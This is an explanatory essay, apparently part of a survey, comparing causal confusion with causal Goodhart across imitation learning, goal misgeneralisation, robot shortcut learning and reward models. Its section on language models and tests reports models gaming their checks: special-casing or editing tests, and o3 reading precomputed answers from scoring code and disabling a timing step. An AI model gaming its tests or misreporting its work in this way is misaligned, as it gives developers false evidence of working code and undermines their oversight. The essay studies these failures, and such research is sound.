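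## Do interaction, varied data or larger models remove the error?

Invariance methods need someone to choose and label environments. Most developers of large models instead collect as much varied data as they can, train a large network to predict it, and often let the network learn from its own actions afterwards. More data, larger networks and learning from actions could each correct a model's mistakes about causes, but none does so reliably.

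### Shorts, ice cream and the sun

Robert Kirk and David Krueger argued in 2022 that training on a fixed dataset (offline training) can leave a model causally confused at any scale. In their example, someone wears shorts and buys ice cream when it is sunny. A model that sees the clothes and the purchases but not the weather may learn that wearing shorts leads to buying ice cream.

Some invented figures show how this goes wrong. Suppose the person wears shorts on 90 percent of sunny days and 10 percent of other days. They buy ice cream on 80 percent of sunny days and 10 percent of other days, whatever they are wearing.

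| Data | Ice cream when the person chose shorts | Ice cream when a friend made them wear shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Place where half the days are sunny | 73% | 45% |
| Place where a tenth of the days are sunny | 45% | 17% |
| Equal numbers of days from both places | 66% | 31% |

A model trained in the ordinary way on the pooled data predicts 66 percent, which is wrong in both places. Adding more data in the same proportions does not help. Either the training data would have to include sunny weather as often as it occurs where people use the model, or the model would have to receive the place as an input. The error arises only when the weather is hidden, because a model that received the weather as an input would predict 80 or 10 percent in either place, depending on the weather, and ignore the shorts.

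A label for the place would correct the forecasts in the middle column, but it would not fill in the right-hand column. A model that knew the place might still hand out shorts if it used its forecasts to sell ice cream. Kirk and Krueger were particularly worried about developers training a model to predict and then letting it act, because its actions create situations missing from its training data. They left open whether fine-tuning, a smaller round of further training, would solve the problem.

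One objection is that large models learn from text, which often describes causes. A model can read that hot weather increases ice cream sales, just as most people learn science from books rather than from their own experiments. A large model may also be able to infer a hidden variable, such as the weather from a diary entry that mentions sunscreen. Kirk and Krueger reply that a model can guess at hidden variables but cannot know which guess is right without labels or data from interventions. This is true for the table that lists only clothes and purchases, but much less so for a diary with many other clues.

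A model is also right to learn the correlation. In the sunnier place, 73 percent is the correct forecast for someone who chose to wear shorts. A model could learn this, also learn that handing out shorts does not increase ice cream sales, and use whichever fact applies. The argument therefore shows that more data of the same kind may not be enough, but it does not show that large models must be confused.

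### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network can learn from records how to discover causes for itself. The strategy has two stages, first setting each variable in turn to see what changes and then using the results to reach a goal. A network that copies the first stage in a system the records never described will still collect the causal information it needs.

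In their simplest experiment, a causal graph linked five variables, A to E, and changed in every episode. An expert set each variable once and then chose the best intervention for raising a particular variable. The network learned by behavioural cloning. In its training data D never influenced E, even indirectly, but in the tests the strongest influence on E ran through D. The network still earned nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations.

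A harder version had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to experiment on only those five, including in combinations that did not appear in training.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In the puzzle, one feature (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward, and the model had to find out which feature it was. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the answer was always one of the same two features. Chinchilla could then discover by experiment that the third feature determined the reward in a new puzzle, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

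Explanations helped even in a test where the rewarded object always had a unique colour, shape and texture, so the rewards did not show which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape when one object no longer had all three unique features. The same held for colour and texture.

These results refute the idea that a model trained on records can learn only correlations. They don't refute Kirk and Krueger, because the records in the main experiments contained interventions and the network could intervene in the tests. When Lampinen and colleagues only let it observe in the tests, it could not identify the causes. As they point out, the results of an experiment are still interventional data when somebody reads about them. Scientific papers and accounts of debugging contain many such results, but a table of clothes and purchases contains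 none.

Longer or better-directed training on a fixed dataset can reduce causal confusion, as long as the dataset contains a few exceptions to the misleading correlation. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, built datasets for three tasks: obeying traffic lights, finding a goal in a maze and racing a car. Most of the data supported a misleading correlation, and a few examples contradicted it. Causal confusion decreased as training went on, even when the algorithm drew examples at random. It decreased much faster when the algorithm favoured examples on which several copies of the network disagreed.

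### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

In the five-variable experiments, the network could find out everything the expert knew. Experts often know more than the model can find out, like the driver who hears a horn that the cloned policy cannot detect. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "self-delusion" for what can happen to a model that imitates such an expert.

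Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize in it and one with a frog. Somebody tells the expert where the prize is, and the expert always opens the right box. A model trained on records of this learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. If the model has to choose without being told, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty:

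P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½

The expert's choice was evidence about where the prize was, but the model's own choice is not.

The error can also grow with experience. In a second example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. An imitator starts by giving each machine a 20 percent chance of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is best by three, which lowers the chance to about 8 percent. But if the imitator treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it also multiplies the odds by six. The odds therefore double, and the chance rises to 33 percent.

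The imitator becomes more confident in any machine it plays, even when it loses. Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of 20 rounds. In one, the imitator played the same wrong machine 19 times and won only five of the 20 rounds, and in another it also favoured a wrong machine. When the researchers treated its past actions as interventions, it was playing the best machine nearly every time by the end of all three runs.

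Language models face the same problem because the text they generate becomes part of the input for their next prediction. If a model has just produced a false statement, it may then predict what a writer who believed that statement would write.

Ortega and colleagues' remedy, like DAgger, lets the model act during training and has the expert show what they would have done at each point. Here the expert's answers are needed because the expert knows things the model does not. No amount of recorded demonstrations can in general replace these answers, even if the recordings include every possible sequence of events, unless the designer makes assumptions about the expert's hidden information. The problem is small when the model's observations soon reveal that information.

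Many developers now train language models further on the results of the models' own actions. Lampinen and colleagues expect such training to produce more reliable causal strategies than passive training alone.

### Asking for a high return

Some methods are designed to learn good behaviour from records without imitating everything in them. A Decision Transformer, for example, learns to predict the recorded action from the situation and the return, which is the total reward that followed. The user then specifies a high return, and the model outputs actions it associates with that return.

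*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows that this approach does not distinguish lucky outcomes from skilled play. Suppose half of the recorded plays in a game are safe ones that always score 1 point, and the other half are gambles that score 5 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Only gambles score 5, so a policy given a target return of 5 will always gamble and average 0.5 points, half of what it would get by playing safe. Unlimited data would not help, because the true value of P(gamble | return of 5) is 1. The paper proves that such policies can reliably achieve only goals that do not depend on chance events in the environment.

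Ortega and colleagues give a causal explanation. Choosing which return to ask for is an action that has no effect on the hidden state of the world, but the model treats that choice as evidence about the state. In the gambling example, it treats the request for 5 points as information that the gamble will win.

This comes close to causal Goodhart by Garrabrant's test, because selecting records with a return of 5 finds winners but setting the requested return to 5 does not create any.

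### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) assume that an agent already performs well when conditions change and ask what it must have learned. They measure its performance by regret, δ, which is the expected utility of the best policy minus that of the agent's policy.

"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proves that if an agent's regret stays below a fixed limit δ under a large enough set of distribution shifts, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices alone. The model includes every variable that influences the utility. When δ is small, the errors in the model's probabilities are at most proportional to δ, and they disappear when δ is zero. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find a low-regret policy.

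A simple bet illustrates the method of proof. An agent wins a point for correctly guessing whether tomorrow will be sunny or rainy. Somebody tells it that they will force rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of sun is s, the chance of sun is now (1 − q)s, and a perfect agent switches its bet from sun to rain when this falls to one half. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then s is 0.8. If the alternative to forcing rain is forcing the air pressure high, instead of leaving the weather alone, we can calculate P(sun | do(high pressure)) from the new switching point. Enough bets of this kind recover the whole causal graph.

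The assumptions are demanding. The agent must do well under every mixture of local interventions, including those on variables it cannot see. A local intervention sets or alters a variable without regard to the others. An agent that copes with only a few kinds of change may have learned much less about causes. The agent also needs a suitable policy for each shift. In the simplest case, it has one because somebody tells it what has changed. Finally, some relevant variable must be hidden from the agent, because otherwise one policy would be best under every shift and its choices would reveal much less.

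The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not change the environment in ways that affect its utility. A bet on the weather satisfies this assumption, but most reinforcement learning tasks do not. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks that violate it, but those are the tasks in which an agent can manipulate a correlate.

The theorem shows that an agent with low regret under all these shifts must have learned the causes, but not that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt stress that rewarding good performance may not be enough to produce one. If the training data fit two causal graphs equally well, no amount of training on those data can reliably produce an agent that copes with every shift. A large model trained on purely observational data faces the same limit, which supports Kirk and Krueger on one point.

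### The coin that never moved

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it with PPO, so the agents learned from their own actions. The reward was correct, with 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. But during training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues put it in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

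They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. The coin still had some influence on the agent, which missed it somewhat less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible.

The agent acted throughout its training, but it could experiment only with its own movements. It could not move the coin away from the end of the level, so it could not learn from experience whether the reward came from the coin or from reaching the end. Even the right experiments may not prevent the error. Ashton's DQN dog pressed the button in training and still learned to rely on it.

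Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin in the test levels, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

Other tasks needed more variation. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Varying one feature also doesn't help an agent distinguish between others that always appear together. In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line that could be anywhere, so training never showed whether colour or shape mattered. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, they chose the gem 89 percent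 of the time.

Under Garrabrant's test, the CoinRun failure is not causal Goodhart. In the training levels, running to the end caused the agent to get the coin. This stopped being true because the researchers moved the coin, and a run that reached the end by chance would also miss it.

### Robots that follow the camera angle

Large robot datasets contain plenty of variation, but it is often arranged badly. Open X-Embodiment holds over a million recorded episodes, collected by different teams with their own cameras, rooms and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three policies trained on this dataset to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a can of Coke instead, a task that occurs only in a different part of the dataset.

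Xing and colleagues blame a lack of diversity within each part of the dataset and a lack of overlap between the parts. For two equally large parts with no tasks or viewpoints in common, they measure the association between task and viewpoint as

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropy, in bits, of the tasks and viewpoints within each part. If each part has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the measure is 1, so the viewpoint reveals the task completely. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each part, C is 8 and the measure falls to one third. But the viewpoint still shows with certainty which part of the dataset a task comes from. Only overlap between the parts can remove that clue.

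To test this, they trained policies in simulation on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera and object positions, and then swapped the combinations. More variety within each set and a smaller distance between the sets both reduced the use of shortcuts, except that a policy without language input gained nothing from more object positions. Variety did harm when it created new associations. Going from two viewpoints to ten, with a separate viewpoint for each task, reduced one model's success on swapped combinations to zero.

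The policies in these tests included π0, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. π0 had already been trained on a large amount of robot data, but it still learned the shortcut when Xing and colleagues fine-tuned it. On a real robot, it learned two tasks, each filmed by a different camera, and succeeded only 20 percent of the time when the cameras were swapped. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras, raised the success rate to 75 percent.

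The robot wrongly conditions on a correlate. It uses the camera viewpoint to decide which task to do, but it does not move the camera to make a task succeed.

Larger or generally better models do not reliably avoid the error. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several vision-language-action models on the same demonstrations. SmolVLA, one of the smallest, never carried out the task that matched the viewpoint instead of the instruction, while π0 and its successor π0.5 did so almost every time. They also replaced SmolVLA's vision-language model with the one that had the best average benchmark scores of those they tried. The modified model often followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction and rarely succeeded.

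Their repair, called task scrubbing, adds a classifier that tries to identify the task from the image features, and trains the image pathway to make this difficult. This keeps the image features changing, so the written instruction becomes a more stable signal of the task. The image features still contain information about the task, since new classifiers trained afterwards could recover it.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, called DILL. DILL first trains an encoder on pairs of clips that show the same movement with different viewpoints, backgrounds or lighting, so that it captures the movement regardless of how the scene looks. The policy then learns to predict the encoder's output for the next few moments and uses that prediction to choose actions.

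The table gives success rates on combinations of task and visual cue that training had not included.

| Study and policy | Repair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues: π0, real robot | third object filmed from both cameras | 20% | 75% |
| Xing and colleagues: π0, real robot | synthetic images from the other camera | 20% | 55% |
| Gerigk and colleagues: π0, simulation | task scrubbing | 0% | 48% |
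| Gerigk and colleagues: π0.5, simulation | task scrubbing | 0% | 28% |
| Gerigk and colleagues: SmolVLA, simulation | task scrubbing | 10% | 73% |
| Kim and colleagues: own model, simulation | DILL | 0% | 58% |
| Kim and colleagues: own model, real robot | DILL | 29.7% | 80.2% |

With task scrubbing, π0 stopped taking the shortcut altogether and did as well as before on familiar combinations. But π0.5 still took the shortcut about 90 percent of the time in one of three training runs, and its average success on familiar combinations fell from 66 to 45 percent.

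More varied images do not fully explain the gains from DILL. Kim and colleagues trained an ordinary policy on the same altered images and tested both policies under new camera positions, lighting, backgrounds and image noise. The ordinary policy succeeded 38.2 percent of the time and DILL 69.1 percent. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* that too many synthetic images can make a policy worse. They also report that their method for choosing the proportion of synthetic data before training improved success in new conditions by over 54 percent.

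These repairs still need someone to know what might go wrong. Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength of task scrubbing partly by its results on the swapped combinations, much as IRM needed data from the test environment on Colored MNIST. They tested only two tasks at a time. Kim and colleagues chose in advance which kinds of visual change the encoder should ignore. Their method does not cover misleading patterns in object layout or in the demonstrators' habits. They also warn that a background can be irrelevant in one task and important in another, so a policy that always ignores the background may lose information it needs.

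## Where does the correspondence break down?

Causal confusion always involves a policy that has learned something false about its task, such as a robot that follows the camera angle instead of the instruction. Causal Goodhart can happen when nobody is mistaken, or when the mistaken party is not the one who acts. It also needs a proxy that somebody can change, and many features that networks learn do not clearly qualify.

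### Causal Goodhart without a mistake

Manheim and Garrabrant's wind-farm planner, whose turbines slow the wind, can run into causal Goodhart without misunderstanding anything. Suppose a lone turbine produces 9 units of power, and each further turbine lowers the output of every turbine by 1. With n turbines, the total is n(10 − n). A planner who knows this builds five and gets 25 units, the most the site can produce. A planner who trusts the original wind survey builds nine, filling the site, and expects 81 units but gets 9. Only the second planner has made a mistake, but both have broken the relation between the survey and the output, since their turbines no longer produce the 9 units each that the survey implied.

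Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relation between goal and proxy, so both planners cause one. Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, argues instead that every Goodhart problem comes from misunderstanding causes. On this account, a Goodhart failure occurs when the goal changes less than someone expected and they then realize they should have acted differently. The planner with five turbines has no reason to wish they had acted differently, so their case doesn't count as a Goodhart failure.

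Mateusz adds that, strictly speaking, nobody can break a complete causal graph by intervening on its variables. If an intervention seems to do so, the graph left something out, which here would be the arrow from the turbines to the wind. That is correct, but it doesn't refute Manheim and Garrabrant, because the survey stops predicting the output whatever the planner knew. Their definition concerns when a measure stops being informative, whereas causal confusion is much closer to the other definition, which concerns when somebody chose badly.

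*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 conference talk, proposes a criterion that does not depend on anyone's beliefs. Optimising a proxy stops being useful when further improvements in the proxy no longer bring matching improvements in the goal. The second turbine adds 7 units, the fifth adds 1 and the sixth takes 1 away, although by the survey's figures each adds 9. Even if wind surveys predict the output of lone turbines very well, the planner cannot use that correlation to decide when to stop building.

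The wind farm is not a case of causal Goodhart under Garrabrant's sampling test. The planner already samples by choosing a windy site instead of trying to make a site windy, and the shortfall remains.

### Models that are right about their tests

Many language models now learn to program through reinforcement learning, with rewards based on automated tests. A model can pass a test by special-casing it, which means writing a program that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer.

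*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models do this and similar things by making the tests contradict the instructions. In one task, the program must count the integers from 10 to 20 that are divisible by 3 and have as many even digits as odd ones. The correct answer is two (12 and 18), but the altered test requires three. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions over the tests, so any program that passes violates the instructions.

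OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the altered tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs in real software projects, when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and 54 percent when the tests contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench, which has shorter, self-contained problems, it passed only 2.9 percent of the tasks with one wrong value. In the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased the test, while Anthropic's Claude models mostly edited it, which the instructions forbade.

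A model that special-cases a test correctly predicts what will make the test pass, but passing the test is not the same as doing what the developer wants. Ashton's DQN dog, by contrast, had a correct reward but a wrong estimate of what pressing the button would achieve.

The models could also often recognise the contradiction. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 percent under a looser prompt to 1 percent under one that told it to stop and report flawed tests. Some of the cheating under looser prompts may reflect an unclear request, since the loosest prompt also asked the model to pass all the tests.

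*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a more direct check by METR, an independent evaluator. METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program instead searched the scoring code for the answer that the scorer had already computed, and disabled a step needed to measure the program's running time. When METR asked o3 whether this plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, however, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted.

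METR found such behaviour in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, but in every run on one task from another set, RE-Bench. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling rates like these, because they depend on the task and on the software around the model. In one comparison it cites, DeepSeek-V3 exploited its reward in 0.6 percent of cases, while R1-Zero, a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. METR also notes that its evaluations give the model no reward. The cheating is therefore evidence of what the model learned in earlier training.

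Newer models still cheat. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR was trying to estimate the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure reliable.

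Whether these models recognise that they are cheating is less clear than o3's ten answers suggest. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers tests in which models hack into simulated systems within set rules. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules, which is plausible in tasks that call for hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found stronger signs of intent in games, where models restated the rules in their reasoning before breaking them and almost always cheated again after cheating once.

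In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-Coder-14B as it learned to exploit flaws in its tests. They trained it on programming problems and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. They measured whether the programs worked with a complete set of tests that they never used in training.

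The score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the score on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86. By the end, about 65 percent of the model's programs passed the incomplete tests and failed almost all of the complete ones. Beigi and colleagues also had the model assess a fixed set of such programs at different stages. Between steps 40 and 200, the share that its reasoning treated as correct solutions fell from 82 to 14 percent, and the share it identified as wrong rose from 11 to 74 percent.

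So the same trick can begin as something like causal confusion and continue after the confusion is gone. An observer who saw only the programs could not tell the two stages apart. In the later stage, the model also shows a good grasp of causes. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes partway through training, the model moved to the remaining one, and its descriptions of how that loophole worked improved 12 to 17 steps before it began using the loophole more.

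### Who is the regulator?

Whether special-casing counts as causal Goodhart depends on whose goal and proxy are meant. Manheim and Garrabrant give a teacher who changes pupils' grades as an example of metric manipulation, but they add in a footnote that this holds only if the teacher is the regulator. If the school pays teachers according to their pupils' grades, the school is the regulator and the teacher is an agent with different interests. Changing the grades is then a cobra effect, a form of adversarial Goodhart, even though it works by metric manipulation.

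They describe the incentive behind a cobra effect as a change in the agent's goal:

G<sub>A, new</sub> = G<sub>A, old</sub> + M<sub>R</sub>

In a normal cobra effect, the agent raises the regulator's metric, M<sub>R</sub>, through some cause that the regulator had overlooked or assumed to be fixed. There is also a non-causal kind, in which the agent only selects. For example, a model might write twenty honest programs and submit whichever happens to pass an incomplete set of tests.

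If the developer is the regulator and the model is the agent, special-casing is a normal cobra effect. If the model is the regulator and its only goal is to pass the tests, there is no Goodhart failure, because the tests are not a proxy. If its goal is instead to solve the user's problem, the tests are its own proxy, and special-casing them is a causal Goodhart failure that undermines that goal. This last reading is hard to reconcile with o3's answers about its graphics program, because o3 would have been defeating its own goal while correctly describing how it did so.

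Ashton treats the learner as the regulator and classes the barometer problem as metric manipulation. This works because the dog loses reward, which is its own measure of success. A model that special-cases its tests gains reward, so the developer is the more natural regulator in that case. The correspondence is still imperfect, because Manheim and Garrabrant's formula assumes an agent that had a goal before anyone offered it an incentive, and a policy trained from scratch has no such goal.

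The choice of regulator affects which remedy makes sense. The dog lacks information, so a record of its last action would probably help. More information may make special-casing worse, and METR suspects that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench partly because it could read the whole scoring function. With special-casing, the developer's side needs correcting. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating almost disappeared, although the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. When models could flag a faulty task and stop, cheating on contradictory SWE-bench tests fell from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, but the option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

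Correcting the reward late may not undo what the model has learned. When Beigi and colleagues switched to the complete tests, the cheating rate fell from 40 to 3 percent. When they switched back 80 steps later, frequent cheating returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

The result of Garrabrant's test also depends on the population the samples come from. Among programs written by people who never saw the tests, passing is good evidence that a program works, so sampling passing programs from that group removes the failure. Sampling from the late outputs of Beigi and colleagues' model would not remove it, because most of that model's passing programs are cheats. Garrabrant's test gives a clear answer only if the samples come from cases where nobody was aiming at the proxy.

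### Features that nobody can set separately

The expression do(X) assumes that someone could set the variable X without also changing other things that affect the outcome. A barometer's needle, a dashboard light and a pasted background meet this condition fairly well, but the tone of a written answer may not.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) considers reward models that depend on hidden factors such as topic and tone. These can be as hard to separate as length and quality, because the training data contain almost no informal answers to questions about work. In experiments with a controlled correlation between two factors, reward models did much worse on examples that broke the correlation.

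Somebody could fill that gap by writing the missing answers, but there are many ways to make an answer informal, and they may have different effects. Suppose that adding contractions raises readers' ratings by 2 points and adding slang lowers them by 10. The effect of do(informal) is then undefined until someone specifies which words to change. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses "feature-level exploitation" for policies that amplify traits, such as politeness, that have no causal link to quality. Whether a trait has such a link may likewise depend on how the policy amplifies it.

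Researchers can intervene exactly on a network's internal activations, but they may not know what they have changed. Beigi and colleagues looked for directions in their model's activations that correspond to judging correctness, predicting what the tests accept and reasoning about loopholes. For each, they subtracted the average activation on examples with low scores from the average on examples with high scores:

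v = mean(h | high score) − mean(h | low score)

They then removed part or all of that direction from the activation h:

h′ = h − α · (v · h / ‖v‖²) · v

where α sets the strength of the intervention. Removing all three directions lowered the cheating rate by 26 percentage points. Accuracy on programming problems without any mention of tests hardly changed, falling from 61 to 59 percent. Removing random directions had less effect on cheating, so the chosen ones do matter.

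But the intervention also reduced the number of programs that passed the incomplete tests honestly and solved part of the task, and it increased ordinary failures. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the directions affect behaviour shaped by the evaluator in general, and do not present removing them as a clean remedy. The method makes such side effects likely because v also includes anything else that differs on average between the high-scoring and low-scoring examples, so the direction is itself a correlate of the concept it is named after.

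Half of Garrabrant's test still works for such features. People can collect informal answers because they recognise them, but they must decide how to make an answer informal before they can compare those answers with ones that somebody made informal.

### Other ways to classify the failures

Several other schemes classify Goodhart failures by their causes, and each handles some of these difficulties better than Garrabrant's four types do.

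One scheme classifies Goodhart failures by comparing what the designer wants with the reward as designed and as implemented. If even the best reward that a given formalism allows falls short of what the designer wants, the failure is regressional. If the designer chose a worse reward than the best one available, the failure is extremal. Tampering, in which the agent changes the reward's implementation, counts as causal Goodhart. For example, an agent rewarded for delivering diamonds might rewrite its reward function to reward delivering rocks.

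This settles who the regulator is, since every gap starts from the designer's wishes, and it allows for an agent that understands exactly what it is doing. However, it separates similar tricks. Editing a test is a causal failure because it tampers with the implementation, while special-casing the same test is an extremal failure because it exploits a badly designed reward. The scheme also has no obvious place for the barometer dog, whose reward was well designed and correctly implemented, unless the dog's learned liking for high readings counts as a second specification inside the first.

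Another scheme classifies proxies by their position in the causal graph. Fertiliser is a parent of the harvest, a program's test results are a child of its correctness, and the barometer's reading is a sibling of the weather. A disconnected proxy, such as the number of pirates as a measure of the world's temperature, has no causal link to the goal. Setting a parent can change the goal, at least up to a point, but setting any of the others cannot. The scheme predicts what an intervention will do without requiring anyone to be mistaken, so it covers both the confused dog and the informed programmer. It doesn't identify whose proxy is involved, and it cannot classify a feature that is not a distinct variable.

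Mateusz's typology builds on that scheme by classifying errors according to which part of the causal graph somebody got wrong: its structure (which arrows exist), its functions (how strongly and in what form causes act) or its randomness (how the chance factors are distributed). They may have learned that part wrongly, or learned it correctly before either conditions changed or their own intervention altered it. Causal Goodhart is an error about structure, and extremal Goodhart is an error about functions.

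This removes the mismatch over false beliefs by making every Goodhart failure an error. But a model that knowingly special-cases its tests then commits no failure, so the error has to be the developer's. The typology also assumes, for simplicity, that people learn the graph by observation alone and intervene afterwards, which leaves out reinforcement learning. Finally, it classifies any intervention that affects the measure both directly and through the goal as regressional. A program that solves half a task and special-cases the rest would fit that description, although nothing about it is random.

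*On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, 2025) stays closest to machine learning, because its graphs include the inputs a model learns from as well as the goal, the proxy and any hidden variables. It distinguishes ordinary confounding, a new structure it calls mirror confounding, and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. It concludes that learning without regard to the causal structure leads to a mismatch between goal and proxy. This connects causal confusion to Goodhart's law more directly than the other schemes do, but the conclusion concerns learners that ignore the causal structure, so it doesn't cover a model that exploits a loophole it understands.

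All four schemes start from already identified variables, so none solves the problem of features that nobody can set separately.

### The failures compared

In the table, "who acts" means whoever makes the proxy or correlate unreliable. The last column assumes training data from several labelled environments.

| Failure | Goal | Proxy or correlate | Who acts | Who is mistaken | Causal Goodhart by the sampling test? | Could invariance help? |
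|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog presses the barometer's button | Walks in good weather | High reading | The dog | The dog | Yes | Yes, if the data include presses and record them |
| Wind farm slows the wind | Power | Wind survey | The planner | Nobody, if the planner allowed for it | No | Yes, if past sites had different numbers of turbines |
| Classifier relies on the background | Recognising birds | Water or forest | Nobody | The classifier | No | Yes, if the pairing of birds and backgrounds varies |
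| Contributors add lakes to photographs | Pictures of waterbirds | Classifier's score | The contributors | The website | Yes, but adversarial | Against this trick, but not against better forgeries |
| Cloned driver obeys its brake light | Driving like the expert | Brake light | The clone | The clone | Yes, though nobody is trying to turn on the light | Yes, if some cars have faulty lights |
| Robot arm spins | Reaching the target | Learned reward | The policy | The reward network | No, mostly extremal | Only if the data include fast spinning |
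| Language model pads its answers | Good answers | Length, through the reward model | The policy | The reward model | Yes for padding, no for selecting long answers | Only if the effect of length varies between environments |
| Policy gambles when asked for a high return | High average reward | Requested return | The user | The policy | Nearly | No, because only gambles reach that return anywhere |
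| CoinRun agent runs past the coin | Reaching the coin | End of the level | The researchers | The agent | No | Yes, if the coin's position varies |
| Robot follows the camera angle | Following instructions | Viewpoint | The researchers | The robot's policy | No | Yes, if the same tasks appear from different viewpoints |
| Model special-cases its tests | Working programs | Tests passed | The model | The developer, if anyone | Yes, if the samples come from programs not aimed at the tests | Only if some environments close the loophole |
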